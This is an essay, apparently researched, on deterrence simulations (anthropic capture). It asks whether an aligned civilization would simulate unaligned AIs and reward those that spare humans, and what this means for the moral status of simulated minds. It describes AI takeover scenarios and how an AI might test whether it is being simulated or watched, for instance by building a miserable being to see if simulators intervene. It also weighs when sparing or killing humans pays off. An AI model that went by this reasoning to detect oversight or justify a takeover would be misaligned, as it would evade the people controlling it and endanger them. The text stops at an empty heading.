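# Should an aligned civilization simulate unaligned AIs, and would it keep its promises to them?

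## What would an aligned civilization simulate, and what would it promise?

A deterrence simulation is a hypothetical simulated world in which an artificial intelligence seizes control from the humans who built it. Whoever runs the simulation decides whether to reward the AI based on how it treated those humans. Nobody can build one today. The idea grew out of a long-running worry that an AI far more capable than people could end up with goals that give no weight to human welfare, and could kill everyone because it had other uses for the planet.

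An *unaligned AI* here is one that is able to take over its world and is indifferent to the people in it. An *aligned civilization* is a society that, through better luck or better work, built a superintelligence (an AI well beyond human ability in nearly every field) that shares its values, and so it controls large resources, perhaps many galaxies. In the proposal, the aligned civilization uses a little of its resources to simulate worlds where people built an unaligned AI instead, and rewards the simulated AIs that spare their humans. An unaligned AI in *base reality*, the world that nobody simulates, can't be sure that it isn't one of the simulated ones, so it has a reason to spare the humans around it too.

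The scheme is strange mostly because people who are already safe use their own resources to try to help people who live somewhere else. Those they try to help live in a *lost world*, a world in base reality where an unaligned AI has already taken over.

### The offer

The fullest version is in an essay David Matolcsi published on 29 September 2024. In it, the aligned civilization builds many worlds, each containing a society on the verge of advanced AI. The worlds have to seem real to a young AI that is just clever enough to take over and hasn't had time to build much smarter successors. Matolcsi expects computer simulations to be convincing enough. If they aren't, the civilization could set aside real planets, let life evolve there until it builds AI, and hide the rest of the universe behind a false sky.

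Then an unaligned AI takes over, and the simulators watch what it does. To pass, it must secure its position, prevent anyone from building a rival AI, and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm the humans. It must let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, interfering only as much as necessary to stop them from wiping themselves out with some new technology.

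The AI has to bind itself before it tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, because an AI that had already satisfied itself that it was in base reality would have nothing to gain from sparing anyone. Building much smarter successors counts as trying to find out, and so does large-scale space colonization, which would force the simulators to fake a much bigger world. Once it has bound itself, the AI can conquer the rest of the universe if it likes. It will probably grow more confident that nobody is simulating it, since few simulators would use the computing power needed for a world that size, but by then the restriction is already in its code.

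If the AI passes, and the civilization's own superintelligence agrees that the commitment is sound, the simulators reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in the real universe. It may use these as it pleases, short of torturing sentient beings. If it harmed the humans, or started testing first, the simulators stop it and at most give it a server to run on. Matolcsi would reduce the ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over, but would still give it two for leaving some humans permanently alive and free. He would add up to ten for improvements to Earth that he approved of and its inhabitants didn't much mind. He admits that he made the numbers up. An AI that could have schemed but let its training give it human values would get at least as much as one that took over and then handed power to an aligned successor, since otherwise the arrangement would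 reward takeovers. Every being in these worlds should also end up glad that it existed, though this condition has its own difficulties.

Matolcsi drafted different terms for an AI that cares only about its own survival or about finishing some large but limited task. Under them, the AI is certain to survive if it creates a successor aligned with humanity and hands over power. It has a 50% chance of surviving if it only leaves humans safe and free, and at most a 25% chance if it doesn't cooperate at all.

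Nobody tells the AI the terms of this offer, so it has to infer them from what people have written and from asking who would bother to simulate Earth at this moment. Matolcsi published mainly to supply some of that evidence. Turchin (2021) goes further in *Message to Any Future AI* by addressing the AI directly. He assumes that an AI interested in improving itself will read whatever humans have written about self-improving AI.

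### Where the idea came from

The earliest version that later writers cite is a message Rolf Nelson sent in 2007 to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. Nelson imagined two futures. In one, people invent a friendly AI by 2040. In the other, a rogue AI gets loose whose only goal is to calculate some quantity to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to do so. Nelson publicly promised that if the friendly AI came, he would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI, with the same beliefs and observations, and run it up to the point of decision. If the copy tried to destroy mankind, he would shut it down before it finished its calculation. If it relented and made itself friendly, he would let it finish.

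Nelson's version included a threat as well as a reward, and he used the word "punish" himself. The punishment was shutdown, and he didn't mention torture. The reward, permission to complete a finite calculation, was also small and would take very little of a rich civilization's resources. He needed an AI that could be satisfied, and his terms would have offered much less to one that wanted as much of the universe as it could get.

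Nelson also made a second promise, which Turchin quotes. After the friendly AI arrived, Nelson would ask it which promise he could have made in 2007 would have worked best on a rogue AI, and then act as though he had made that one. Turchin saw a weakness in the whole plan, because the rogue AI might not believe that Nelson would ever have a friendly AI at his disposal, or that a friendly AI could model the rogue AI accurately.

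Nelson had modest hopes. *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), which he posted on his blog that December, cites a philosophical precedent, Adam Elga's 2004 paper on "Dr. Evil." In that paper, a villain learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, with experiences identical to his own, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should give in, though he was "not entirely comfortable" with the result. Nelson guessed that Elga, if he answered honestly, would say he wouldn't give in himself. An earlier post on the same blog listed ways an AI might be impossible to deter. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, its makers might program in the axiom that its world is real, or its goals might refer explicitly to things outside any simulation. Nelson thought the chance of success was small but not negligible, and that with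 so much at stake the attempt might still be worth making.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea *anthropic capture* in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum entry on the term defines it as a control method in which the AI thinks it might be in a simulation, and so tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. "Anthropic" refers to reasoning about where one is likely to be, given one's existence and observations.

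In December of the same year, Bostrom (2014) explored relying on distant AIs instead of simulators in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*. Suppose that programmers can't yet write human values into an AI. They might still give it one odd desire that it can't satisfy alone, for instance that every region of the universe should contain a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte data file. Alien superintelligences could make cookies using almost no resources. In exchange, they would get some influence over what this AI does at home, and if a few of them cared about species like ours, they might use that influence to have the AI look after humans.

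Bostrom worked through an example with a paperclip maximizer, a standard example of an unaligned AI, which wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It controls 100 billion galaxies, and the desire for cookies has a weight of 0.1. He estimated that it would give up a billion galaxies to get one more per cent of alien AIs to bake. Even if the aliens captured only 1% of that surplus, only 1% of them had any human-friendly values, and those values had only 1% of the influence, humans would still receive a thousand galaxies. His own formula seems to give a tenth of this, because a weight of 0.1 on a change of 0.01 is worth a thousandth of the AI's holdings. The AI would then trade 100 million galaxies and humans would receive a hundred, still far more than the one planet they are asking to keep.

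Matolcsi's essay revised the terms of Nelson's simulations. The reward became real planets, which even an AI with unlimited appetites would want, and the request was reduced to a single planet. For most AIs, the server replaced shutdown as the standard penalty.

### Two chances in three

An example from the debate beneath the essay shows how an AI could estimate the chance that it lives in a simulation. Suppose that half of a hundred civilizations align their AI, and that each of these later runs two deterrence simulations. The fifty that lose control produce fifty unaligned AIs in base reality, and the other fifty simulate a hundred more. All 150 see the same sort of world, so an AI that can't tell which of them it is should assign a two-thirds probability to being in a simulation.

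A real AI would know far more than those two figures, including the strength of gravity on its planet, how many eyes its makers have, and who ran the company that trained it. Matolcsi answers that these details are no more surprising in base reality than in a good simulation, so they don't change the odds.

One critic objected that simulators have to guess what sort of AIs arise in worlds they never see, and their guesses will spread over many more possibilities than physics actually produces. Any particular real AI should then suspect that nobody has simulated anything quite like it. The critic later dropped this objection, partly because simulators don't have to invent their AIs from nothing. They could find a young species in their territory that was about to build one, and watch. He also accepted that an AI should take the deal even from simulators who guess badly, as long as the simulations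 are convincing and the simulated AIs' values don't differ from those of real AIs in a way it could predict. He still held that an invented world would have a hard time fooling a superintelligence, and that seems right to me, so the two-thirds figure depends on how good the simulations are.

### The bargain as an inequality

Whether an AI that is probably in a simulation has reason to behave well depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Let *a* be the share of civilizations that align their AI, *n* the number of simulations each of these would run, *h* the chance that it runs them, and *k* the chance that it rewards the AIs that pass. Let *R* be the reward and *C* what an AI in base reality gives up by sparing its humans, both measured in planets. Suppose the AI values resources linearly, as a paperclip maximizer does, so that a tenth planet is worth as much to it as the first.

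Now consider a policy of sparing humans, which every such AI follows wherever it happens to be. For each civilization that exists there are, on average, *a·h·n* simulated AIs, and each can expect *k·R* planets. There are also 1 − *a* unaligned AIs in base reality, and each gives up *C*. The policy pays when

*a·h·n·k·R* > (1 − *a*)·*C*.

With *a* = 0.5, *n* = 2, *R* = 10, *C* = 1 and both chances set to 1, the left side is 10 and the right side is 0.5, which favors cooperation by a factor of twenty. The calculation leaves out all of the universe except the one planet, because an AI in base reality keeps the rest whichever policy it follows.

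A factor of twenty leaves a lot of room for doubt. The AI would still accept the deal if *h·k* were just above 0.05, or if both promises were certain but only just over one in 21 civilizations succeeded. Below these thresholds, the civilization has to offer more. If only one in a hundred succeeds, two simulations with a reward of ten planets each give the AI an expected gain of 0.2 planets against an expected loss of 0.99, so it would refuse. Ten such simulations raise the gain to 1.0, which is barely enough. For a linear AI, only the product of *n* and *R* matters, so one simulation with a reward of a hundred planets would work equally well. The value of *C* is much less certain than "one planet" suggests, because sparing humans may also slow the AI down.

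The inequality also holds only if the simulators who matter want humans spared. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, on the companion website to the book If Anyone Builds It, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, says an AI has no particular reason to believe this, since some other simulator might be upset if it *didn't* kill the humans. Matolcsi replies that the descendants of a species like ours are the most obvious candidates to be simulating a moment like this one, and that they have a clear motive to care how it turns out. His reply rests on a judgment about motives, which calculation can't settle.

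Unaligned AIs could run simulations too. A victorious one might fill its universe with copies of its early life, so that its younger self would think it unlikely that humans were simulating it. This would invalidate the two-thirds figure, but it wouldn't change the inequality, because a simulation in which nothing depends on the AI's behavior adds nothing to either side. To change the result, the victor would have to reward its copies for refusing to cooperate, and a paperclip maximizer gains no paperclips by giving planets to a copy that will use them just as it would have. An AI that cares about its own survival might reason differently, and Matolcsi admits he doesn't know how to analyze that case.

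### Acausal trade and two theories of choice

Many people in the debate describe the scheme as *acausal trade*, an exchange between parties who can't communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* explains it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose the players are in separate rooms, and each has a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each can check whether the other would accept a deal to cooperate and keep it, and each knows that the other is checking. So they can both cooperate without communicating. In another example from the essay, very similar to the scheme discussed here, a superintelligence that wants paperclips spares a small civilization in its own universe, and in exchange a benevolent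 superintelligence in another universe turns an uninhabited star into paperclips.

*Causal decision theory* is the view that one should choose the act whose effects are best. It gives no reason to make a trade like that, since nothing done in one universe affects the other. It can still recommend sparing humans, provided that the simulations really exist and the AI doesn't know whether it is in one. If it is, sparing humans causes the payment. With the figures above, the AI expects to gain two-thirds of ten planets and lose one-third of one, a net gain of about 6.3 planets. If the AI learns that it is in base reality, it no longer has this reason to spare humans, which is why the offer requires it to commit before it finds out.

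*Updateless decision theory* is the view that you should follow the policy that looked best before you learned which situation you are in. In the standard example, which Slate Star Codex also gives, God tosses a coin. On tails he would have given you $1,000,000, but only if he predicted that you would hand him $5 on heads. The coin has come up heads, and he asks for the $5. Paying now has no good effects, so under causal decision theory you should refuse. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $499,997.50 on average, so under updateless decision theory you should pay. An AI that reasoned this way might spare its humans even if it knew it was in base reality, because the policy of sparing them earns it planets in the worlds where humanity won. The aligned civilization would not strictly need to simulate the AI, because an accurate prediction of its behaviour would be enough.

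### Two promises

The chances *h* and *k* correspond to two separate promises: to run the simulations, and to reward the AIs that pass. The civilization has to keep the first promise before any simulated AI exists. If it never ran them, it would leave no AI unrewarded, and the people in lost worlds would never find out. By the time it has to keep the second, a particular AI has permanently bound itself, expecting a reward that the civilization's ancestors encouraged it to hope for, and is waiting for an answer.

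The chance that the civilization runs its simulations and the chance that it rewards the AIs in them have the same effect on the inequality. With the same figures, if the civilization has a one in ten chance of running the simulations and always rewards the AIs, the left side falls to 1, still twice the right side. The left side is also 1 if the civilization always runs them and rewards the AIs one time in ten. But the AI should give a one in six chance to being in a simulation in the first case, and two in three in the second. A civilization that was merely curious about its past might run any number of these simulations and reward no one. An AI that expected this could be almost certain that it was in a simulation and still have no reason to spare anyone.

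## Who in the simulations could be harmed, and could they be left out?

A deterrence simulation contains a whole society on the verge of advanced AI, and if that society resembles the present Earth, it has about eight billion people in it. In the example from the debate, fifty successful civilizations ran a total of a hundred simulations for the sake of people in fifty lost worlds. If simulated people count morally, those civilizations would be exposing 800 billion of them to unaligned AIs to protect 400 billion. The simulators would step in once an AI turned on its humans, but it might already have killed many of them while taking over.

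Whether a simulation can harm anyone inside it depends on who in it is a *moral patient*, a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. Matolcsi (2024), whose essay *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* sets out the scheme, would prefer that the simulated people and animals weren't moral patients. He suggests making them *p-zombies* (philosophical zombies, which behave just as people do but feel nothing), or having consenting actors from outside the simulation play them. If the AI would notice, he would instead create people who do feel and give them an afterlife good enough that they end up grateful. He has no such substitute for the AI, and he thinks nobody can guarantee that it isn't a moral patient. His reason has more to do with evidence than with the nature of minds.

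### People, animals and the AI

Philosophers usually tie moral status to one of two things, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, call sentience (the capacity to feel) and sapience (a group of higher capacities such as self-awareness and responding to reasons). They hold that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of or how they came to exist. So harming a simulated woman could not be excused on the grounds that she was made of software or created for an experiment. But this applies only if she has the same experience as a woman of flesh and blood, which is disputed.

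Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that one being deserves less moral consideration than another only if the two differ in some relevant way. They think some possible AIs wouldn't differ from us in any relevant way, and so would deserve the same consideration. They deliberately keep this conclusion weak, but point out that someone who sees no relevant difference in beings who live entirely in simulated worlds could extend it to them.

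An animal needs only to be sentient to be harmed. If a simulated hen feels pain, the pain is bad for her even if she has no concept of herself. A copy of the present Earth would have far more animals than people, many of them on factory farms. Matolcsi includes animals in his rule that every created being should end up happy to have been created. It is hard to apply this rule to a fish, which presumably has no view about having been created.

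The AI is the oddest case because it may have the higher capacities without feeling. Ward's *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* proposes agency, theory of mind (the ability to model what others think) and self-awareness as necessary conditions for being a person. It finds surprisingly inconclusive evidence on whether current language models meet them. An AI that outwits its makers, predicts how they will react and wonders whether its world is real would seem to meet all three. If conditions like these are enough for moral status, making the AI unfeeling wouldn't stop it from being a moral patient. The simulators can't take away its agency either, because they are running the simulation to see what it chooses.

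*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) also leaves room for grounds of moral status other than sentience and sapience. An earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), discusses digital minds whose claims on resources might be stronger than any human's. The AI might then be the most important moral patient in its world, even though most of the worry about these simulations concerns the humans. Matolcsi thinks it is bad to work against another agent's goals even if that agent isn't sentient in a way you care about, and worse if it is.

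### Is a detailed simulation of a person a person?

Functionalists think a simulated being could have a mind. They define a mental state by the role it plays, so pain is the state that injury causes and that makes you wince, complain and avoid whatever hurt you. On this view, anything with states that play all the right roles has a mind.

David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for a view close to this in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Suppose a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip that takes the same inputs and sends the same outputs, then replaces another, and so on until none are left. Since each chip does what its neuron did, you behave the same throughout and say the same things about what you see. If the silicon version of you feels nothing, your experience must have either vanished at one particular chip or faded along the way. If it vanished,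 replacing one neuron among tens of billions took you from full experience to none. If it faded, then at the halfway point you would look at a ripe tomato, experience only a trace of red, and sincerely insist that the red was vivid, even though nothing was wrong with your reasoning. Chalmers found both possibilities much harder to believe than your experience staying the same.

Chalmers also did more than any other philosopher to make zombies famous. Yudkowsky (2008) sums up the zombie argument in *Zombies! Zombies?*: if a world physically like ours but without consciousness is possible even in theory, then consciousness must be something over and above atoms. Chalmers accepts that argument, but he also thinks that the laws of our world tie experience to functional organization. So he wouldn't expect simulators to get a zombie by copying a person's organization into a computer.

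Unlike the surgeon's patient, a simulated person has no chips in her head. For a functionalist this difference hardly matters, because a program that models every neuron has a state for each one, and those states affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons do.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory conflicts with Chalmers's view. According to the theory, how conscious a system is depends on how much its physical parts together constrain one another's past and future states, beyond what they do separately. Billions of neurons in a brain feed back on one another, while each transistor in an ordinary computer directly affects only a few others, whatever program is running. Tononi and Christof Koch concluded in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015) that such a computer would have almost no experience even while faithfully simulating a human brain.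 They therefore have to accept the result Chalmers wanted to avoid, that someone whose neurons were moved one by one into an ordinary computer would lose almost all experience but go on describing their experience in detail. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out, and Tononi accepted, that the theory also makes a large enough grid of simple logic gates more conscious than a person, though the grid does nothing anyone would call thinking.

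Others think consciousness needs biology. John Searle compared simulating a mind to simulating a storm, which doesn't get anyone wet. Anil Seth argued in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that experience probably depends on being alive, because the brain's most basic job is to keep the body alive. A functionalist can answer that minds may be more like arithmetic than like storms, since a computer that simulates adding two numbers really does add them.

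Experiments haven't settled this. In a 2025 *Nature* study, the Cogitate Consortium tested integrated information theory against global neuronal workspace theory on 256 people, and the results conflicted with important predictions of both.

This doubt would not apply to Matolcsi's fallback, in which life evolves on real planets under a false sky. People who evolved there would be biological, so on all these theories they would feel as much as anyone on Earth.

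### What a careful simulator would do

Suppose the simulators think there is only a 5% chance that their simulated people can feel. If each simulation has eight billion people, the expected number who could be harmed is still 400 million per simulation. To bring that number below one, the simulators would have to put the chance below one in eight billion. Few people trust expected values at such small probabilities, but "probably not conscious" is still a weak defense when the population is this large.

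Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend against designing AIs whose moral status is unclear. A simulator could follow such a rule either by using puppets so crude that nobody could mistake them for people, or by creating beings who plainly are people and treating them as such. The rule would forbid running a very lifelike population without knowing whether its members are people.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Nonperson Predicates*, worried that an AI trying to predict people could create people by accident, because it will build models of them, and good enough models may be people themselves. You can predict where a planet will be without building anything that resembles a planet, but it isn't obvious that you can do the same for a person. He wanted a test that returns 1 for anything that is a person and either 1 or 0 for anything that isn't, so a 0 means that the model is certainly safe to run. False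 alarms are acceptable as long as the test never misses a person. Such a test is easier to build than a full theory of consciousness, because the builders can combine several partial tests and run a model if any one of them clears it.

Bostrom later called this danger *mind crime* in *Superintelligence*. He imagined an AI that creates vast numbers of conscious simulated people to learn about human psychology, then destroys them when they are no longer useful. A deterrence simulation would include people on purpose, and they would have to be convincing, so Yudkowsky's test would have the most trouble clearing this kind of model.

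An aligned civilization may be able to resolve all of this uncertainty by asking its superintelligence. Matolcsi relies on this when he says he would give two planets to an AI that killed everyone's bodies but kept their minds running as software, if the superintelligence assured him that the copies felt much as the originals did. But an unaligned AI in a lost world would still have to guess what the civilization had found out and what it had decided to do about it.

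### Unfeeling people, actors and rough sketches

Some alternatives to functionalism, if true, would make it easy to simulate humans who feel nothing. Under integrated information theory, for example, the simulators could run complete brain simulations on ordinary computers without hurting anyone. If functionalism is true, simulating a complete brain creates a person, so the simulators would have to produce the same behavior another way, for instance with puppets controlled by a system that has learned how people talk and act.

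Puppets might be convincing in conversation, but an AI that has taken over a planet can examine their brains. Matolcsi's terms would encourage some AIs to do this, because he offers two planets for preserving people as software. An AI that took this option would scan brains, and the simulators would have to supply brain data that worked when the AI ran it. On the functionalist view, running that data would create people, so the AI would be creating them inside a world whose designers had taken care to leave them out.

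Actors avoid some of these difficulties because the feeling in the simulation belongs to someone who agreed to be there. The simulators need eight billion actors for each world, or fewer who each play many parts. The actors must be good enough to fool an AI that excels at reading people, and willing to keep acting for as long as the test lasts. Making them forget that they are acting could make them more convincing. But then a woman who is terrified during the takeover can't choose to stop, and she consented only before she knew what the terror was like. If the actors keep their memories, they can leave or reduce the pain, though they may act less convincingly. A superintelligence could play every part itself, but if it had to model each character in great detail to perform convincingly, Yudkowsky's worry would return and the model might be the victim.

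Both substitutes can also make the AI harder to reward. Matolcsi points out that some AIs may have goals about the humans in their particular world. An AI like that may lose interest in those humans when it learns that they were zombies or actors, and the simulators would have to find something else it wanted.

A third method is to simulate most of the world coarsely and add detail only where the AI looks. The past is the easiest part to leave out. If the simulation starts a few years before the takeover, with archives, scars and memories already in place, nobody has to simulate the wars of the last century. Animals could be simplified too. A commenter on Matolcsi's essay guessed that simulators wouldn't model creatures as simple as fish in enough detail to make them conscious, partly for ethical reasons and partly because of the computing power required. Simulating coarsely saves computing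 power in general, but it only works if the simulators can follow the AI's attention and fill in details that agree with everything it has already seen. That gets harder after the takeover, when the AI has sensors everywhere and closely studies the people it most needs to understand. The simulators may have to simulate the whole brain of someone who was only a face in a crowd a few hours earlier.

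The simulators could also avoid creating anyone by using a young species in their own territory as the test. The people at risk would then exist anyway, but the civilization would be letting an AI take over their planet when it could easily have prevented the takeover. This option also works only if such species exist. Matolcsi would still run some invented worlds, preferably with zombies or actors, so that an AI that eventually noticed there were no friendly aliens within reach would still have a reason to behave.

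### Predicting the AI instead of running it

The substitutes above keep the AI in the simulation. Another commenter on Matolcsi's essay proposed removing it too. Under this proposal, instead of simulating a world, the civilization would predict what an unaligned AI would do and reward it accordingly. If it predicted that a certain kind of AI would spare its humans, it would fill ten planets with whatever that AI wanted, and no one would have been put through a simulated takeover.

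This works on an AI that follows updateless decision theory, but not on one that follows causal decision theory. A causal AI spares its humans only because it might be in a simulation, and if it knows that the civilization only makes predictions, it knows it isn't in one. Matolcsi doesn't want to rely on the AI being updateless, because he expects that the AI that takes over could easily reason causally, as he thinks many people do.

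The prediction also has to be accurate without containing a mind. Matolcsi wasn't sure this is possible for a complex agent, and he put the chance that the civilization would need some sort of simulation after all at about 50%. There is some hope, because the civilization only has to predict a single choice, which is much less than a whole life. You can often tell that a friend will turn down a drink without imagining her in any detail. But the AI's choice comes after a long chain of reasoning about simulators, payments and risks, and a prediction that skipped this reasoning might be wrong. The civilization might be able to prove something about a whole class of AIs, for example that any AI which values resources linearly and follows updateless decision theory will accept an offer this generous. Such a proof wouldn't need to contain a mind, but the civilization would learn little from it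 about AIs with messier goals.

### The evidence leak

If the aligned civilization has a rule against simulating AIs that can feel, then an AI in base reality that can feel and knows about the rule can conclude that it isn't being simulated. It can then treat its humans however it likes. This is why Matolcsi says that the simulated AI can't be guaranteed to lack feeling. An actor can't play the AI either, because an actor would know it was acting, so the real AI could tell that it wasn't an actor.

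The same thing happens with any moral rule that an AI can see being broken. If the AI knows that the simulators follow the rule and sees it broken, it learns that it is in base reality.

A stricter rule makes the leak larger. With two simulated AIs for every real one, an AI starts with a two-thirds chance of being simulated. If half the simulated AIs feel nothing, a real AI that knows it feels can rule out being one of those. That leaves one simulated AI for every real one, so the chance falls to one half. If nine in ten of the simulated AIs feel nothing, it falls to one in six, and if all of them do, to zero.

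The deterrent can still work if only a few of the simulated AIs can feel, because the original offer was so generous. In the earlier example of fifty real AIs and a hundred simulated ones, suppose that every real AI can feel but only six of the simulated ones can. If the AIs spare humans, the real ones give up a planet each, or fifty in all, and the six simulated ones that can feel earn ten each, or sixty in all. An AI that can feel would therefore still accept the offer, though it would think itself a little over eight times as likely to be real as simulated. If only five simulated AIs can feel, the gains equal the losses, and with fewer the offer fails unless the civilization raises the reward. An AI that values resources linearly would accept even if only one of the hundred simulated AIs could feel, provided the reward were more than fifty planets.

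So a civilization that wanted to protect AIs could make most of the simulated ones unfeeling and concentrate the rewards on the few that can feel, but it could not be known to have made all of them unfeeling. The same figures apply if an AI is unsure whether the simulators excluded every feeling AI. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that they did, it should still expect enough feeling AIs in the simulations to make the offer worth taking. It has reason to refuse only if it puts that chance above 95%.

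Moral rules also differ in how much they reveal to an AI about whether it is in a simulation. If the simulators refused to allow famines, an AI could learn from news of a famine that it was in base reality. A rule that simulated humans mustn't feel anything is much safer, because the AI can't observe their feelings directly. The people in a lost world might each be certain that they were conscious, and Matolcsi treats his own consciousness as some evidence that he isn't in the type of simulation he proposes. But people couldn't pass this evidence on to an AI. Astral Codex Ten's *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* argues that zombies would also describe an inner life, so these descriptions wouldn't help an AI tell them apart from conscious people. However, if unfeeling humans need unusual brains, an AI could scan a few people, find every neuron in working order, and conclude that they were real.

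A promise of a good afterlife gives away the least information, because the simulators keep it after the simulation ends and nothing that happens inside can show that they have broken it. The afterlife might not make up for what came before, and Matolcsi acknowledges that not everyone thinks every harm can be compensated.

### Could an AI use the fact that it feels?

All those figures depend on the assumption that a feeling AI can know that it feels and act on that knowledge. A commenter disputed Matolcsi's claim to know that he wasn't a zombie, and the same objection applies to an AI.

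The commenter imagined a program running on a server rack painted either red or blue. The program can check the color only by calling a function, which has always returned "blue". It suspects that similar programs run on red racks and that their function also returns "blue". It can't find out the color of its own rack by calling the function again. Similarly, a person who checks whether he is conscious always gets the answer yes, and so does his zombie twin.

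Someone else replied that the zombie doesn't really get an answer. If a belief is a state of information processing, then people and zombies both believe they are conscious. If it is something you experience, then only people have beliefs, and having one proves that you aren't a zombie. Some philosophers hold a more careful version of this, that we are *directly acquainted* with our experiences, so having one is enough to know infallibly what it is like. Shabasson (2024) describes this view in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* but doesn't hold it. He contrasts it with causal accounts, in which we learn about our experiences through processes such as representation, which can go wrong.

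Even if the acquaintance view is right, it doesn't help an AI decide what to do. A third commenter said that what matters is how your thinking affects the world, and that your thinking can't give one output when it is conscious and another when it isn't. If two AIs run the same computation, one with feeling and one without, they send the same commands. The one with feeling may know something its twin doesn't, but that knowledge can't change whether it spares the humans or kills them. *What Knowledge of Consciousness Says about Theories of Consciousness* discusses a similar problem raised by the philosopher Robert Kirk: if consciousness has no physical effects, it is hard to see how our bodies could have any access to it.

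That seems right for exact twins, but it closes the leak only in some cases. Two AIs can run the same computation and differ in feeling only if functionalism is false. Suppose integrated information theory is true, and a real AI feels because its makers ran it on unusual, brain-like chips. The simulators could run the same AI on ordinary chips, where it would feel nothing, and neither AI could tell which it was. The civilization could then keep its deterrent without making its simulated AIs suffer. If the real AI also runs on ordinary chips, neither AI feels anything, so there is no difference between them to leak.

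If functionalism is true, the simulators can't remove an AI's feelings without changing its computation, so to avoid creating AIs that feel, they have to simulate AIs of some other design. A real AI could then examine its own workings, find the structure that produces feeling, and conclude, without any special insight into its inner life, that the simulators never run anything built like it. Whether Matolcsi is right about the leak therefore depends on whether functionalism is true, as does whether the simulated humans are people. If it is true, the leak is real and his zombies are hard to make, but if it is false, both problems may be much easier to solve than he thinks.

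### An AI that could never be glad to exist

Matolcsi keeps his rule that every created being should end up glad to exist, even though he can imagine an AI for which this is impossible. This AI is always miserable, in proportion to how much of the universe isn't yet paperclips. It is unhappy that it came into existence, but it doesn't want to be shut down because it still wants to make paperclips.

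If an AI like this woke up in base reality, it could reason that decent simulators would never have created it, so it must be real and could kill everyone. Matolcsi accepts this gap in the deterrent because he thinks never creating such a life matters more, and he takes comfort in such an AI being quite unlikely.

Doubts about whether an AI can know that it feels make little difference here. "I would never, on reflection, be glad that I was created" is a judgment, and an AI can find out what it would judge by thinking about it. A simulated AI running the same computation would reach the same judgment, whether or not it felt anything, and the simulators' rule would forbid them to create it. They could avoid this only by deciding that an unfeeling AI's regrets don't count, which is hard to reconcile with Matolcsi's concern for agents that may not feel.

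An ordinary AI could try to exploit the same rule by building a miserable being and waiting to see whether anyone intervened. If nobody did, it would have evidence that no decent simulator was watching. Matolcsi counts this as testing whether the world is a simulation. His terms forbid such tests until the AI has bound itself to leave the humans alone, and he says the simulators would stop this one before the being existed. An AI in base reality could still carry out the test, but only by risking its ten planets.

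Altering the miserable AI's mind until it was content would satisfy the rule in a way, but Matolcsi already doubts whether simulators may tamper with the minds of the beings they create. Predicting the AI's behavior without creating it is more promising. If the civilization can do this and the AI follows updateless decision theory, the civilization could make ten planets' worth of paperclips in exchange for the humans' lives. The AI would then have a reason to spare the humans even though it knew it was real, and it would be very slightly less miserable.

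## Is it permissible to create minds for this purpose?

Suppose no substitute works, and an aligned civilization can run convincing deterrence simulations only if some of the beings inside them can suffer. Whether running them is permissible also matters to an AI in a lost world, because a civilization with good values won't run simulations it thinks are wrong.

Writers had raised this moral problem before Nelson made his promise in 2007. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Nick Bostrom suggested that advanced civilizations might ban simulations of their ancestors because of the suffering inside them. He wasn't sure such a ban would be right, since most of us think it is good that the human race exists. In *Historical Simulations* (2006), Jenkins expected a future society to overcome any ethical and legal obstacles. His message to other scholars that year, *comments on ethical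 & legal issues of simulation?*, listed some uses for the simulations: nostalgia, historical research, backing up civilization in dangerous times, and testing new kinds of AI. He also predicted that, to avoid simulations running inside simulations, each one would end at the point in history when its inhabitants could build their own, which he put at about 2050. Ending a simulation would kill all its inhabitants unless someone moved them out first.

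### The gladness rule

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi's main condition for running these simulations is that the simulators do all they can to ensure that every being they create is eventually glad to have been created. A simulated woman who has suffered badly gets an afterlife good enough to make her grateful for her existence as a whole. The AI gets its planets if it takes the deal. If it refuses, it normally gets a safe retirement on a server, partly because Matolcsi wants every AI to benefit from being alive, whatever it chooses.

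The rule permits any amount of suffering as long as the sufferer eventually thinks it was worth it, so the sufferer must still exist to make that judgment. In software this is fairly easy, because the simulators can save the woman's state at the moment of death and keep running her elsewhere. On the real planets that Matolcsi keeps as a fallback, his tiny observation robots would have to record every dying brain in time. On some views of personal identity, the result would be a new person with the dead woman's memories, so the simulators would be compensating somebody they had never hurt.

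The simulators could also edit the woman's mind until she felt grateful, which would meet the wording of the rule but defeat its purpose. Matolcsi recognizes that gratitude is harder to achieve if simulated people keep their free will. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan says he would hand back his ticket to a paradise that depended on the torture of one child. A simulated Ivan could refuse in the same way after a thousand pleasant years, and a population of eight billion would probably include a few people like him. The simulators could still fulfill a duty to do everything in their power, even if those few were never grateful. But Matolcsi applies a stricter standard to AIs. He would refuse to create one that could never be glad to exist, even though this weakens the deterrent. If he applied that standard to humans, he could hardly simulate any world of free people.

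### Glad to be alive, and still wronged

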